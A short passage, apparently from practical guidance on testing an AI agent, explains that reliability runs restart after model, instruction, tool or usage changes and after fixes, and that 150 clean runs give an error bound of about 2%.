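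The ordinary tasks take longer. He should repeat them when the model, its instructions or its tools change, or when employees start using the agent for a new kind of work. If he has 150 clean runs from before a model change and 150 from after it, only the later 150 count for the new model, so the bound is 2%, not 1%. The count also restarts at zero after he fixes a failure.
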